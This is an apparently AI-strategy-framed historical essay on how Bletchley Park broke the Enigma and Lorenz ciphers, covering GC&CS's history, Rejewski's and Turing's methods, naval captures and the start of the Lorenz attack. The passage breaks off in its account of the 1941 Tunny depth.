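# Bletchley Park codebreaking: how a narrow technical lead became military effect, and what it implies for AI

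## Bletchley Park, the German cipher machines and the question of speed

Bletchley Park, a country house in Buckinghamshire, England, housed Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), during the Second World War. Its staff read German radio messages enciphered on two kinds of machine, the Enigma and the Lorenz. Ultra was the British name for intelligence gained by breaking these and other high-grade enemy ciphers, including Italian ones. Allied commanders used it in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean and western Europe.

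Britain gained a technical lead over Germany when it learned to read ciphers that the Germans believed unbreakable. Did that lead change the fighting within months, and what did it take besides codebreaking? The evidence on speed is mixed. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, dated the start of Ultra's contribution to the spring of 1941, eighteen months into the war (*The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, 1992). By then GC&CS had been producing Enigma decrypts regularly for a year. The decrypts came in volume during the campaigns in Norway and France in 1940, but the forces could do almost nothing with them because they lacked secure procedures and people who knew how to handle them. Yet after GC&CS got into the German navy's Enigma at the beginning of June 1941, losses to U-boats (German submarines) fell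 sharply from July.

That second date is why strategists of artificial intelligence (AI) care about Bletchley Park. A new technology usually takes a long time to produce results, because its users must first make the complementary investment, meaning the staff, machines, procedures and training it needs. Bletchley Park looks like an exception, because a small group got ahead on a narrow technical problem and within weeks convoys were steering around the submarines. A country with a lead in AI might hope for an equally quick military effect.

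### GC&CS and its war station

Britain had two codebreaking units in the First World War, which developed separately in the Admiralty and the War Office. In 1919 the Cabinet decided to have one organisation for all the services. The Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS) opened on 1 November under Alastair Denniston, who came from the naval unit. Its public job was to advise government departments on the security of their own codes. It also had a secret directive to "study the methods of cypher communications used by foreign ..." according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1919 Britain's Government Code & Cypher School Established* (2024).

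For most of the next twenty years this meant reading diplomats' telegrams. The National Archives' *Records created or inherited by Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ)*, a catalogue entry with a short official history, explains that the Foreign Office took over GC&CS in 1922 because there was no military traffic worth circulating. The agency added a naval section in 1924, an army section in 1930 and an air section in 1936. It did well against Italian and Spanish messages but made little progress with German ones. Britain therefore had no lead over Germany's machine ciphers until the last weeks of peace, when Polish codebreakers shared their results. The armed services had planned to take back their sections when war came, and dropped the plan only in the final eighteen months before the war. Otherwise, the work on Enigma would probably have been split among the three services.

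Admiral Hugh Sinclair, who directed both GC&CS and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), bought Bletchley Park in May 1938. Total MK's *Secret history of Bletchley Park's 'Captain Ridley's Shooting Party' revealed* (2018) explains that he chose the house because it was close to a major telecommunications network and stood beside a railway junction, with lines north and south and another linking Oxford and Cambridge, where GC&CS did much of its recruiting. On 18 September 1938, as the crisis over Czechoslovakia worsened, 150 people from GC&CS and MI6 moved in. They sent out their first intelligence at six that evening. They stayed three weeks and discovered that they were short of staff, space and telecommunications. The Bletchley Park historian David Kenyon considers this early warning a huge advantage a year later.

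GC&CS moved permanently to Bletchley Park in August 1939. *'A Maudlin and Monstrous Pile'*, Morrison's architectural history of the house, dates the move to 1 August. John Tiltman, who ran the military section, said in a lecture preserved in the National Security Agency's *Cryptologic Fairy Tale* that the naval, military and air sections moved on 15 August. The two dates may refer to different stages of the move. Either way, GC&CS was in place before Germany invaded Poland. It had around 200 staff at the time and nearly 9,000 at the end of 1944, according to the personnel returns cited in *Historicising Knowledge-Intensive Organizations* (Grey and Sturdy, 2006).

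### Radio, ciphers and keys

Germany fought with fast armoured columns, aircraft and submarines, which commanders directed by radio because they could not be connected by telephone wire. The U-boats are the clearest example. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024) describes how a submarine that sighted a convoy reported it by radio, and other boats then received orders to join the attack. But anyone in range with a receiver could pick up these signals, so the Germans had to assume that the enemy was recording every message.

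However good the codebreakers became, they could read only what the Germans sent by radio. Where the Germans had land lines they used them, and the British could not intercept those messages. Hinsley points out that until the end of 1943 the British could not tell from Ultra how strong Germany was likely to be in France, because the German air and ground forces there still communicated by wire.

Enciphering a message means replacing its letters with others according to a rule that the sender and the intended receiver share. With a cipher machine, the rule consists of the machine's construction and its settings for the day, meaning which wheels the operator puts in, in what order and in what position. An enemy who has a copy of the machine still cannot read a message without the settings.

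GC&CS called each German network's own series of settings a key. The air force, army and navy each had several keys, and the settings changed regularly, every day on most Enigma networks. Recovering a network's settings for one day made only that network's messages from that day readable. GC&CS therefore had to break each key separately, and break it again when the settings changed. A break is the recovery of settings that makes a key's messages readable for a day or longer. A decrypt is the original text of one message, recovered in this way.

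Breaking a key was of limited military use if the decrypts came late. GC&CS was reading a key "currently" when it decrypted messages soon enough for forces to act on them. In the first part of the battle of Gazala, fought in Libya in May and June 1942, GC&CS took at least a week to decrypt German army messages. From the first week of June, by Hinsley's account, the average delay was 24 hours.

### Enigma and Lorenz

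The Enigma was a portable machine in a wooden case, with a keyboard and a panel of lamps, one for each letter. It began as a commercial product, and the German Army bought several in 1925 and modified the design (Mowry, 2014, *German Cipher Machines of World War II*). When the operator pressed a letter, a current ran through three wired wheels called rotors to a reflector, which sent it back through the rotors by another path to light a lamp. The lit letter went into the message.

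A single rotor that never moved would give a weak cipher. Mowry shows one that turns ROOSEVELT into SMMGZCZDT. Both Os become M and both Es become Z, a pattern that people routinely solve in newspaper puzzles. In the Enigma, the right-hand rotor stepped forward one place with every letter and at intervals moved its neighbours, so a second O went through different wiring from the first. The rotors returned to their starting position only after 16,900 letters, and the Germans kept messages shorter than that. The military also added a plugboard to the front, which swapped letters in pairs as the current entered and again as it left.

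A printed key list specified which three rotors the clerk should take from a set of five to eight, how to order and adjust them, and which letters to connect on the plugboard. The clerk then picked a starting position for each message. A receiver with the same settings typed in the cipher text and read the original off the lamps. Wilcox puts the theoretical number of arrangements at 3 × 10<sup>114</sup>, though the number available in German practice never came close to that.

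All the German armed forces used Enigma, mostly at the level of an army (a formation of several corps) and below. It suited units on the move but was slow, because one clerk typed while another wrote down each letter as it lit up, and a radio operator then sent the result in Morse code.

The Lorenz machine was an attachment to a teleprinter, a typewriter that sends text over a line or a radio link to a second typewriter. GC&CS called the machine and its traffic Tunny. A teleprinter represents each character as five signals, each either a pulse (x) or a gap (•). The Lorenz used twelve wheels to generate a stream of characters of its own, and it added this stream to the text one signal at a time. Two like signals gave a gap and two unlike signals gave a pulse. Copeland, in *Colossus*, works through the case of the letter M, when the machine happens to supply an N:

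| | Signals |
|---|---|
| M (original text) | • • x x x |
| N (from the wheels) | • • x x • |
| T (transmitted) | • • • • x |

Adding N to T gives M again. The receiving machine, with its wheels in the same position, generated the same stream, so it deciphered the message as it arrived and printed plain German. The operators never saw the enciphered version. They could feed in punched paper tape and send many long messages one after another at high speed.

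This largely explains why the Lorenz carried higher-level messages. Headquarters exchanged long documents, which the Lorenz handled far better than a clerk with an Enigma could. But it was too bulky for a tank or a submarine. A mobile station filled two trucks, one for the radio and one for the teleprinters and a pair of cipher machines. From 1941 Hitler and the High Command increasingly relied on it to reach the commanders of army groups, the largest formations in the field, and by the Allied invasion of France in 1944 the British knew of 26 separate links.

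One surviving decrypt is of an April 1943 message in which Field Marshal von Weichs of Army Group South gave the army's high command an appraisal of the Soviet forces around Kursk, where Germany was planning an offensive. He went through the Soviet reserves corps by corps and estimated on which day of the battle each might appear.

### Dates from 1932 to 1945

Accounts of when the Allies broke Enigma differ by years. According to the History of government blog's *What's the context?* (2019), Polish codebreakers were reading it from 1933. Hinsley writes that GC&CS produced decrypts regularly from the spring of 1940, and Grey and Sturdy write that for the most part the break came only in 1941. These dates are compatible, because keys were broken at different times and GC&CS could lose the ability to read a key it had been reading for months.

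| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1932–33 | Polish mathematicians work out the wiring of the military Enigma and begin to read German messages | History of government blog; Wilcox |
| July 1939 | Poland reveals its methods to Britain and France | Wilcox |
| August 1939 | GC&CS moves to Bletchley Park | Morrison |
| Spring 1940 | GC&CS starts to produce Enigma decrypts regularly, from one key used in Norway and two air force keys | Hinsley |
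| August 1940 | The first operational bombes, electromechanical machines for testing Enigma settings, arrive | Wilcox |
| March 1941 | The British fleet, with the help of a few timely decrypts, wins the battle of Matapan | Hinsley |
| June 1941 | GC&CS begins to read naval Enigma almost currently; the British first intercept Tunny messages | Hinsley; Copeland |
| End of January 1942 | GC&CS stops being able to read the Atlantic U-boats' messages | Hinsley |
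| July 1942 | GC&CS first reads Tunny currently | Copeland |
| December 1942 | GC&CS breaks the U-boats' new key | Hinsley |
| May 1943 | Germany withdraws its U-boats from the North Atlantic | Hinsley |
| March 1944 | GC&CS breaks the Tunny link between Berlin and the German commander in the west | Hinsley |
| June 1944 | The Allies land in Normandy | Hinsley |
| April 1945 | Ten Colossus machines, electronic devices for finding Tunny wheel settings, are at work a month before Germany surrenders | Copeland |

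### From intercept to action

Breaking a message's key was one step in a longer process. People first had to intercept the message, and afterwards they had to translate it, interpret it, distribute the result and act on it, all while protecting the source.

Interception alone employed many hundreds of skilled radio operators, who took down 5,000 messages a day at the height of the war, and a large transport service carried the intercepts to Bletchley Park. After the codebreakers had found the settings, translators had to deal with German full of technical terms. Staff could rarely learn much from a single message. Grey and Sturdy stress that the intelligence came from considering large numbers of messages together, perhaps thousands. To make this possible, the staff kept indexes that held several million items by the end of the war.

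The finished intelligence then had to reach a commander who could use it. At field headquarters it went to a Special Liaison Unit, a small team that received and guarded Ultra and showed it to named officers. The commander also needed forces equal to the task. In May 1941 the defenders of Crete had full details of the German plan of attack in good time and inflicted heavy losses, but they still lost the island.

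The source of Bletchley Park's intelligence was protected at every step, because Germany could change its machines or procedures if it suspected that the British were reading its messages, and the codebreakers would then have to start again. Commanders and allies therefore often received the content of a decrypt without being told its source. For example, five days after von Weichs signed his appraisal of the Kursk front, the British sent Stalin a report based on it that did not reveal where the information came from. Copeland notes that the precaution failed with Stalin, because John Cairncross, a Soviet spy inside Bletchley Park, was already sending the raw decrypts to Moscow.

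## How Enigma was broken

### The path of one letter

Suppose a German clerk presses A on an Enigma whose plugboard joins A to T and I to W. Once the right-hand rotor has stepped, the letter changes at each part of the machine:

| Part of the machine | Letter in | Letter out |
|---|---|---|
| Plugboard | A | T |
| Right-hand rotor | T | P |
| Middle rotor | P | C |
| Left-hand rotor | C | M |
| Reflector | M | O |
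| Left-hand rotor, backwards | O | M |
| Middle rotor, backwards | M | O |
| Right-hand rotor, backwards | O | I |
| Plugboard | I | W |

The lamp marked W lights. The right-hand rotor is the German rotor V. *Action This Day*, Weinbaum's master's thesis on the mathematics of breaking Enigma, gives its wiring. The pairings in the other rotors and the reflector are only illustrative. If the clerk presses A again, the current leaves the right-hand rotor as M instead of P, and the rest of the path changes too.

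The path also works in reverse. If pressing A lights W, then pressing W with the rotors in the same position lights A, so the receiver can decipher the message. The reflector always sends the current back along a different wire from the one it came in on, so no letter can light its own lamp. At any one position, the machine swaps the 26 letters in 13 pairs.

### Counting the settings

From late 1938 an army clerk chose three rotors out of five and put them in order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possibilities. Each rotor could start in 26 positions, which gives 26<sup>3</sup> = 17,576. With ten cables on the plugboard, the number of ways to pair the letters is

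26! / (6! × 10! × 2<sup>10</sup>) = 150,738,274,937,250, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>.

The divisions remove duplicates, since the order of the six unplugged letters, the order of the cables, and which end of a cable goes where make no difference. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> settings. Weinbaum gets 10<sup>23</sup> because he also counts the positions of the lettered ring around each rotor. The ring carried a notch that determined when the next rotor moved.

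Trying all 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> Enigma settings at one per second would take five trillion years. Without the plugboard, there would be only 1,054,560 settings, and trying them all would take 12 days. The plugboard therefore provided nearly all of the apparent security, but it stayed the same throughout a message while the rotors turned. The main Polish and British methods avoided most of the search by finding patterns in the messages that depended on the rotors and not on the plugboard.

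All this assumes that the codebreaker knows how the Germans wired the rotors, which the Poles had to work out first. A single rotor can be wired in 26! ways, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

### How Rejewski found the wiring

The Cipher Bureau of the Polish General Staff began to pick up machine-enciphered German messages in July 1928 but made no progress in breaking them. It then ran a cryptology course for mathematics students who knew German, and on 1 September 1932 it hired three of them, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski. That autumn the bureau put Rejewski to work on Enigma alone. In *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, Rejewski recalls that he had the day's intercepts and a commercial Enigma, which was wired differently from the military version.

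He attacked Enigma through the message key, the three-letter rotor starting position that the sending clerk chose for each message. If every message on a network had started from the same position, an enemy could have lined up the day's messages and solved them column by column. Clerks therefore chose their own positions and had to tell the receiver what they were. Until September 1938, they set the rotors to a basic position that the key list prescribed for everyone that day, typed the message key twice in case of bad reception, and sent the resulting six letters at the head of the message.

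Because of the repetition, the first and fourth letters of every message stood for the same original letter. Rejewski's example has three messages that begin dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. They link d to v, v to p, and p to f. With 60 to 80 messages from one day he could complete such chains for the whole alphabet. One day's first and fourth letters gave

(dvpfkxgzyo) (eijmunqlht) (bc) (rw) (a) (s)

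where the last letter in each bracket leads back to the first. The second and fifth letters gave another set of chains, and the third and sixth a third set.

The chains come in pairs of equal length, here two of ten letters, two of two and two of one. Rejewski proved that they must, because the Enigma at any one position only swaps letters in pairs. This narrowed down which swaps the machine could have made, and he identified the right ones by using the clerks' habit of choosing keys such as aaa. In the example, a and s each stand alone, so the machine must have swapped a with s at the first position and again at the fourth. The key aaa, once encrypted, therefore had to have s as its first and fourth letters. A message that began syx scw also fitted the other two sets of chains, and when Rejewski read its key as aaa, many other keys came out as bbb or ccc. He now knew what the machine did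 to every letter at each of the first six positions, but not its wiring or the day's settings.

He wrote this knowledge as six equations. In the notation of Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, the first is

A = S P N P<sup>−1</sup> Q P N<sup>−1</sup> P<sup>−1</sup> S<sup>−1</sup>

A is the known swapping of letters at the first position. S is the plugboard, N is the right-hand rotor, and P is a shift of one place in the alphabet, which accounts for the rotor's step. Q is the combined effect of the reflector and the other two rotors, which usually stand still for the first six letters. A superscript −1 means the same change in reverse. In the other five equations, P becomes P<sup>2</sup>, P<sup>3</sup> and so on. The three unknowns are S, N and Q, and Rejewski did not know whether the equations had a usable solution.

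In December 1932 Rejewski received German key lists for that September and October. Captain Gustave Bertrand of French intelligence had supplied them, and his source was Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German cipher office. The lists included the plugboard connections, so S was now known. Rejewski could then eliminate Q by multiplying neighbouring equations together. This left a series of known chains, each a copy of the one before, relabelled by the same rule, NPN<sup>−1</sup>. The first pair of chains allowed dozens of rules and the next pair allowed dozens more, but only one rule could fit both pairs. He could read off the rotor's wiring from that rule.

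In practice this failed, because Rejewski had assumed that the military machine connected the keyboard to the rotors in the order of the keys, QWERTZU, as the commercial machine did. The bureau again considered giving up. Around the turn of the year he guessed that the Germans had used alphabetical order instead, and he recovered one rotor's wiring at the first attempt. The Germans used different rotor orders in September and October, which fell in different quarters of the year, so he could solve a second rotor in the same way. He then worked out the third rotor and the reflector with little difficulty.

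### The Polish machines and the handover

Knowing the wiring let the Poles have copies of the Enigma built by AVA, a Warsaw factory. They still had to find the settings every day. At first they used paper methods, which worked because the plugboard then swapped only six pairs of letters and left the other fourteen unchanged. Różycki also found a way to tell which rotor was on the right. If two German texts are written one above the other, the letters in a column match about twice in every 26 columns, because some letters are much more common than others. The matches remain if both texts are enciphered with the same sequence of Enigma positions, and are rarer otherwise. The three rotors had notches at different letters, so Różycki could test where two messages stayed in step to find where the middle rotor had moved, and therefore which rotor was on the right.

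The Poles found a faster method that used the lengths of the chains. The plugboard changes which letters appear in a chain but not how long the chain is, so the lengths depend only on the rotors. At that time the rotors had six possible orders and 17,576 positions for each order, or 105,456 cases. The Poles built a device called a cyclometer, two linked sets of rotors with a panel of lamps, and used it to catalogue the chain lengths for every case. The work took more than a year, but afterwards they could look up a day's setting in 10 to 15 minutes. According to a two-week count early in 1938, they were reading 75% of the Enigma messages they intercepted.

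The Germans kept undoing this work, apparently without knowing about it. In November 1937 they replaced the reflector, just as the catalogue was ready, and the Poles had to start the catalogue again. In September 1938 the Germans let each clerk choose his own basic position, which removed the common starting point that the chains depended on. But clerks still typed the message key twice, and within a week or two the Poles had thought of two ways to exploit this. One was the "bomb", a machine that linked the rotors of six Enigmas and ran through all 17,576 positions in about two hours. It looked for places where the same letter repeated in the doubled keys of three messages. AVA had built six bombs by November 1938, one for each rotor order. The other was Zygalski's set of sheets, which had a hole for every rotor position at which a doubled letter could give the same cipher letter both times.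 With about ten suitable messages, the codebreakers stacked the sheets with the right offsets until light came through a single hole.

Each rotor order needed 26 sheets with about a thousand holes apiece, and by 15 December 1938 the Poles had finished the sheets for two of the six orders. That day the Germans added two more rotors, which raised the number of orders to 60. Rejewski's team worked out the new wiring from the messages of the Nazi party's security service, the SD, which had started using the new rotors but still sent keys the old way. But the team lacked the means to make the 58 more sets of sheets it now needed, and could read army messages only when the Germans used the three original rotors, about one time in ten.

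On 25 and 26 July 1939, in Warsaw, the Poles told the British and French everything they knew about Enigma, and they later sent each a copy of the machine. The British had been stuck on the same problem as Rejewski, which was how the keyboard connected to the rotors. Dillwyn Knox, the senior British codebreaker on Enigma, asked about this first. Gordon Welchman, a mathematician who joined GC&CS that September, believed that Knox had been close to success and lacked only Rejewski's guess about the connection (Welchman (1986), in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*).

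Poland could not afford the sheets, but Britain could, and GC&CS made them in quantity. From January 1940 it broke keys together with Rejewski's team, who had escaped to a French station near Paris. By Rejewski's count, the British found 83 of every 100 keys and the Poles found 17. Every Polish method for finding daily settings stopped working in May 1940, when the Germans stopped typing the message key twice.

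By exploiting two careless habits of Enigma clerks, the army and air force section "managed to hang on by their eyebrows", as Welchman puts it, until the first bombes arrived. Some clerks chose message keys that were easy to guess. Others did not move the rotors far after setting the rings in the morning, so their first messages of the day revealed roughly where the rings were set. John Herivel, a new recruit, had predicted the second habit.

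### Turing's attack with cribs

The British bombe worked on a different principle from the Polish bomb, despite the similar name. It did not use the message key, so changes in how the Germans sent the key did not affect it. Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician who had worked on Enigma with Knox before the war, designed it to test a crib, a guess at part of the original text. *Turing's Treatise on Enigma* (Turing, 1999), a wartime manual that editors later retyped for publication, works through the crib "keine Zusätze zum Vorbericht", meaning "no additions to the preliminary report".

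The codebreaker must first find where in the message the guessed phrase, or crib, belongs. He writes it under the cipher text and looks for a column with the same letter above and below. The Enigma never enciphers a letter as itself, so one such column rules out that placement. At a wrong placement, each column has about a 25 in 26 chance of showing no match, so a 20-letter crib passes the check with probability (25/26)<sup>20</sup>, or about 46%. The check therefore removes slightly more than half of the wrong placements for a 20-letter crib, and nearly 80% for a 40-letter crib.

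Next he looks for letters that the crib and the cipher text connect more than once. Five of the 25 columns in Turing's example are enough to show how this works:

| Position in the crib | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed text | E | I | E | E | I |
| Cipher text | A | E | A | I | A |

The codebreakers called a diagram of these links a menu. Here E connects to A at positions 2 and 5, E connects to I at positions 3 and 10, and A connects to I at position 23. The menu therefore contains loops, or routes that leave E and return to it: E–A–E, E–I–E and E–A–I–E.

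We can assume a rotor order and a starting position, then guess E's partner, the letter the plugboard joins to E. At position 2 the plugboard turns E into its partner, the rotors turn that into A's partner, and the plugboard turns A's partner into A. So a guess at E's partner, together with the known wiring of the rotors, gives A's partner.

Suppose the guess for E's partner is X. At position 2 of Turing's example the rotors swap X with N, so A's partner must be N. At position 5 they swap N with W, so E's partner must be W. But a letter has only one partner, so X is wrong. Suppose instead that the guess is L. At position 2 the rotors swap L with H, which makes H the partner of A, and at position 5 they swap H back to L. At position 3 they swap L with S, which makes S the partner of I, and at position 10 they swap S back to L. The remaining link, at position 23, requires the rotors to swap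 H with S, and they do, so L is consistent with all three loops.

If the assumed rotor setting is wrong and the menu has enough loops, all 26 guesses for one letter's plugboard partner will usually fail. The codebreaker can then discard that setting without testing each of the 150 trillion plugboard arrangements that might have gone with it.

The bombe carried out this reasoning with electric current. It had a set of drums for each link in the menu, wired like the Enigma's rotors, and a motor turned them all in step through the 17,576 positions. Twenty-six wires represented the possible partners of E. Turing and his colleagues asked electrical engineers for a device that would test all 26 at once, but before the engineers had finished, they found a mathematical solution, which was to connect the end of every loop to its beginning. Current that entered on the wire for X came back on the wire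 for W, went round again, and so reached the wire for every partner that followed from X. At a wrong position the current usually reached all 26 wires, but at the right position it could not reach the wire for L, because L leads only to itself. Whenever a wire carried no current, the machine stopped and the operator noted the position.

### Why loops mattered, and the diagonal board

Some wrong positions also stopped the machine by chance. At a wrong position, the letter that comes back from a loop is more or less random, so it matches the guess about one time in 26. Every loop has to match, and Turing concluded that *c* independent loops leave a fraction 26<sup>−*c*</sup> of the false answers. Each rotor order has 26<sup>4</sup> combinations of rotor position and guess, so without any other check about 26<sup>4−*c*</sup> survive: 17,576 with one loop, 676 with two and 26 with three.

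Weinbaum tested this rule by simulation and found it a good approximation. Three loops gave about 30 stops, against Turing's estimate of 26, and one loop gave about 17,004, against 17,576. Since there are only 17,576 rotor positions, a machine that relied on one loop would have stopped at nearly all of them. Turing's original design therefore needed several loops, which meant a long crib, and the codebreakers seldom had one. Long cribs were also risky because the middle rotor moves once in every 26 letters, at a point the codebreaker does not know. If it moved within the stretch that the menu covered, the whole run was useless.

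Welchman solved this by using a property of the plugboard that Turing's design had not used. If the plugboard turns A into N, it also turns N into A. In the example, the false guess X implied that A's partner was N, so N's partner had to be A. N also appears in Turing's crib at the end of a branch that belongs to no loop, and Turing's first design got no information from that branch. Welchman's diagonal board, a grid of 26 by 26 contacts, joined the contact for "A's partner is N" to the contact for "N's partner is A", and did the same for every other pair of letters. Current could then enter the branch from its far end and expose contradictions there.

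Without the diagonal board, the bombe could not have rejected a single position using a 14-letter menu with no loops. Turing calculated that with the board, such a menu would produce about 43 stops per rotor order, and that adding one loop would cut this to 1.6. In *From Bombe 'stops' to Enigma keys*, Carter ran one menu of each kind through a computer emulation of the bombe for all 60 rotor orders. The menu without a loop produced 2,373 stops, or 40 per order, and the menu with one loop produced 101, or 1.7 per order. The loop reduced the stops by a factor of 23, close to Turing's 26.

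GC&CS normally avoided menus that would give more than four stops per rotor order, because staff had to check every stop by hand. According to Carter, a menu therefore needed at least 16 letters if it had no loops, 14 with one loop, 11 with two and 8 with three. Each stop gave only a possible rotor order, a possible position and one plugboard partner. Staff then worked out the other partners and looked for contradictions that the bombe had not detected. In Carter's first example, this reduced 2,373 stops to 16, and the Germans' rules about plugboard pairs reduced them to six. Someone then had to try the missing plugboard connections on a copy of the Enigma until German appeared outside the crib. Carter quotes a wartime source that puts the chance of success at about 30% for a single menu.

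### Why the navy's Enigma was harder

The German navy used the same kind of machine with more care. Its clerks chose three rotors from eight, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible orders instead of 60. They also hid the message key better. Codes and Ciphers' *Bigrams, Trigrams and Naval Enigma* explains that, from May 1937, a clerk took three letters from a book and enciphered them at the day's basic position to get his starting position. He sent the letters from the book instead of the enciphered result, after disguising them with bigram tables, which were printed tables that replaced pairs of letters with other pairs.

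The bombe could in principle test a crib despite all this. But GC&CS had read so few naval messages that it did not know what they were likely to contain. The intelligence staff's "certain" cribs became a standing joke among the naval codebreakers. In August 1940 Frank Birch, the head of the naval section, complained that Turing was wasting good cribs. Erskine (2008), in *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park*, sides with Turing because Birch wanted to run cribs with 100,000 possible answers, which would have taken at least eight months even with enough machines. According to a verdict quoted in *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II*, Turing was at first the only codebreaker who thought the naval problem worth tackling.

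Turing's answer was Banburismus, a method for identifying the right-hand and middle rotors before using a bombe. It was named after Banbury, where its printed sheets came from. The codebreakers in Hut 8, the naval Enigma section, first used the bigram tables to uncover the three letters that each clerk had taken from the book. They could not work out the rotors' starting places from these letters because they did not know the basic position, but every clerk on the network had used the same one. If the three letters for two messages began with the same two, the left-hand and middle rotors had started in the same places for both messages, and the right-hand rotor's starting places were at most 25 steps apart.

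The staff then slid one message along the other and counted how often the same letter lined up in both. As in Różycki's method, there were more matches at the correct offset, because there the same sequence of Enigma positions had enciphered both texts. One pair of messages rarely proved anything, so Turing devised a scoring system, based on Bayes' theorem, that turned each match or mismatch into points for or against an offset. Staff could then add up weak evidence until it was strong enough to act on.

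Each accepted offset showed how many steps separated two of the unknown starting letters. By combining many offsets, the staff could place those letters in the alphabet and identify stretches where the middle rotor had not moved. The Germans had put the notches at different letters on different rotors, so if a rotor's notch fell in one of these stretches, that rotor could not be on the right. Sale, in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, calls the different notch positions a cryptographic mistake.

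Banburismus reduced the number of rotor orders to test from 336 to between 3 and 60. Erskine estimated that a single bombe needed almost seven days to test all 336, and Hut 8 generally had only one available in June 1941, so Banburismus determined whether decrypts would be fresh or a week old. The method needed the current bigram tables and, ideally, 400 messages a day. Hut 8 could reconstruct the tables from messages it had already read, but it needed the tables to read enough messages.

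### The captures of 1940 and 1941

Captured material provided a way out of this circle. The British had taken two of the three extra naval rotors from survivors of the submarine U-33 in February 1940, and the third that August. In April 1940 they captured a German vessel, Schiff 26. Its signal log and two days of plugboard settings let Hut 8 read six days of messages. Sailors apparently looted the ship before anyone had searched it properly. In November 1940 Hugh Foss made the first break by Banburismus, into messages that were six months old.

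The captures of spring 1941 supplied what was missing:

| Date | Vessel | What the British obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 1941 | Krebs, an armed trawler | Enigma keys for February |
| 7 May 1941 | München, a weather ship | Home-waters keys for June and the code for short weather reports |
| 9 May 1941 | U-110, a submarine | Tables for messages that only officers were to read |
| June 1941 | Lauenburg, a weather ship | Keys for July |

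The February keys were out of date when they arrived, but Hut 8 used them to rebuild the bigram tables. About 90% of genuine naval messages contained the word EINS (German for "one"). The staff enciphered EINS at all 16,900 positions with the day's known settings and searched the intercepts for the results. About a quarter of the matches were real, and each of these revealed a message's true starting position and up to three entries in the tables. Codes and Ciphers reports that with the tables complete, Hut 8 broke the traffic for every day of April and May except 6 May, though too late for the decrypts to be current.

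The June keys let Hut 8 read current traffic immediately. They also prevented a setback when the navy changed its bigram tables on 15 June, because Hut 8 was reading everything and could easily reconstruct the new ones. The captured keys ran out at the end of July, and the first six days of August were difficult. After that, Hut 8 failed to break the home-waters key on only two days in the rest of the war, 18 and 19 September. This record does not include the separate four-rotor key that the submarines later adopted.

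### Machine, procedure, theft and mathematics

Some German mistakes came from careless clerks, who chose aaa as a key or left the rotors where they were. Another was in the official procedure, which required clerks to encipher each message key twice. This gave Rejewski his chains even when clerks followed the rules perfectly.

| Break | Weakness of the machine | German procedure or carelessness | Theft or capture | Mathematics |
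|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor wiring, 1932–33 | Usually only one rotor moves in the first six letters | Doubled message key; keys such as aaa | Two months of key lists | Equations between permutations |
| Daily keys, 1933–39 | The plugboard leaves chain lengths unchanged | Doubled message key | None for the catalogue or the sheets | Theorem on paired chains |
| Crib attack with the bombe | No letter becomes itself; plugboard swaps work both ways | Stock phrases | None for the method itself | Loops and the diagonal board |
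| Naval Enigma, 1941 | Notches at different letters | One basic position for the whole network | Rotors, keys and codebooks | Scoring by Bayes' theorem |

The importance of the thefts is the hardest to judge, because nobody can rerun the work without them. Rejewski called the French material "the decisive factor" in finding the wiring. He also described how to find it without that material, by waiting for two days on which the Germans used the same or nearly the same rotor setting with different plugboards. With 105,456 possible settings, he expected such a pair within several hundred days. But the calculation would have been long, and he doubted that his superiors would have kept paying for it with no result in sight.

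Erskine estimates that the captured June keys allowed current naval Enigma traffic to be read about two months sooner. That estimate is for one capture, by which time the naval section had already benefited from several. Sale holds that work on the bigram tables had to begin with a capture, and Welchman also thought that naval Enigma required one. Birch believed after the war that a proper search of Schiff 26 could have given Britain continuous naval decrypts from May 1940, a year earlier than it got them. Erskine considers this speculative but reasonable.

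## How the Lorenz cipher was broken

GC&CS attacked Enigma with a Polish copy of the machine and a series of captured keys, but it had to work out the Lorenz machine's design from intercepted messages alone. Sale writes in *The Lorenz Cipher* that nobody at Bletchley Park saw a Lorenz until the very end of the war. The codebreakers understood its structure from the end of January 1942, according to *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015), the published edition of an internal history that the three codebreakers wrote in 1945. But GC&CS did not read an important link regularly until sixteen months later.

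### Adding a key stream

Gilbert Vernam had invented the Lorenz's method of adding characters in America in 1918. GC&CS called the characters that the wheels supplied the key stream, which is a different thing from a key in the sense of a network's settings. It called the two signals dot (•) and cross (x), so like signals add up to a dot and unlike ones to a cross. Three of a character's five signals are enough to show the weakness of the method. Suppose an operator sends two messages with the wheels in the same starting position:

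| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | x • x | • • x |
| Key stream | x x • | x x • |
| Transmitted | • x x | x x x |

Adding the two transmitted characters gives x • •, and so does adding the two original characters, because the key stream cancels out. An eavesdropper who adds the two intercepted messages therefore gets the sum of the two German texts.

GC&CS called such a pair a depth. To separate the two texts, the codebreaker guesses a word in one and works out what the other would have to be at that point. Tutte gives an English illustration in his 1998 lecture *FISH and I*. The codebreaker tries LONDON at each position in one message until the other message reads IMPENE. That suggests IMPENETRABILITY, which extends the first text to LONDON THOU ART TH, and so on. Once he has a text, he adds it to the transmitted version to get the key stream.

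### The two messages of 30 August 1941

The first Tunny link opened between Vienna and Athens in June 1941. Each message began with twelve unenciphered letters, which the codebreakers guessed gave the starting positions of twelve wheels. Two messages with the same twelve letters were therefore probably a depth. The Lorenz apparently had a device that returned all the wheels to their starting positions, so an operator could easily send a second message without choosing new positions.

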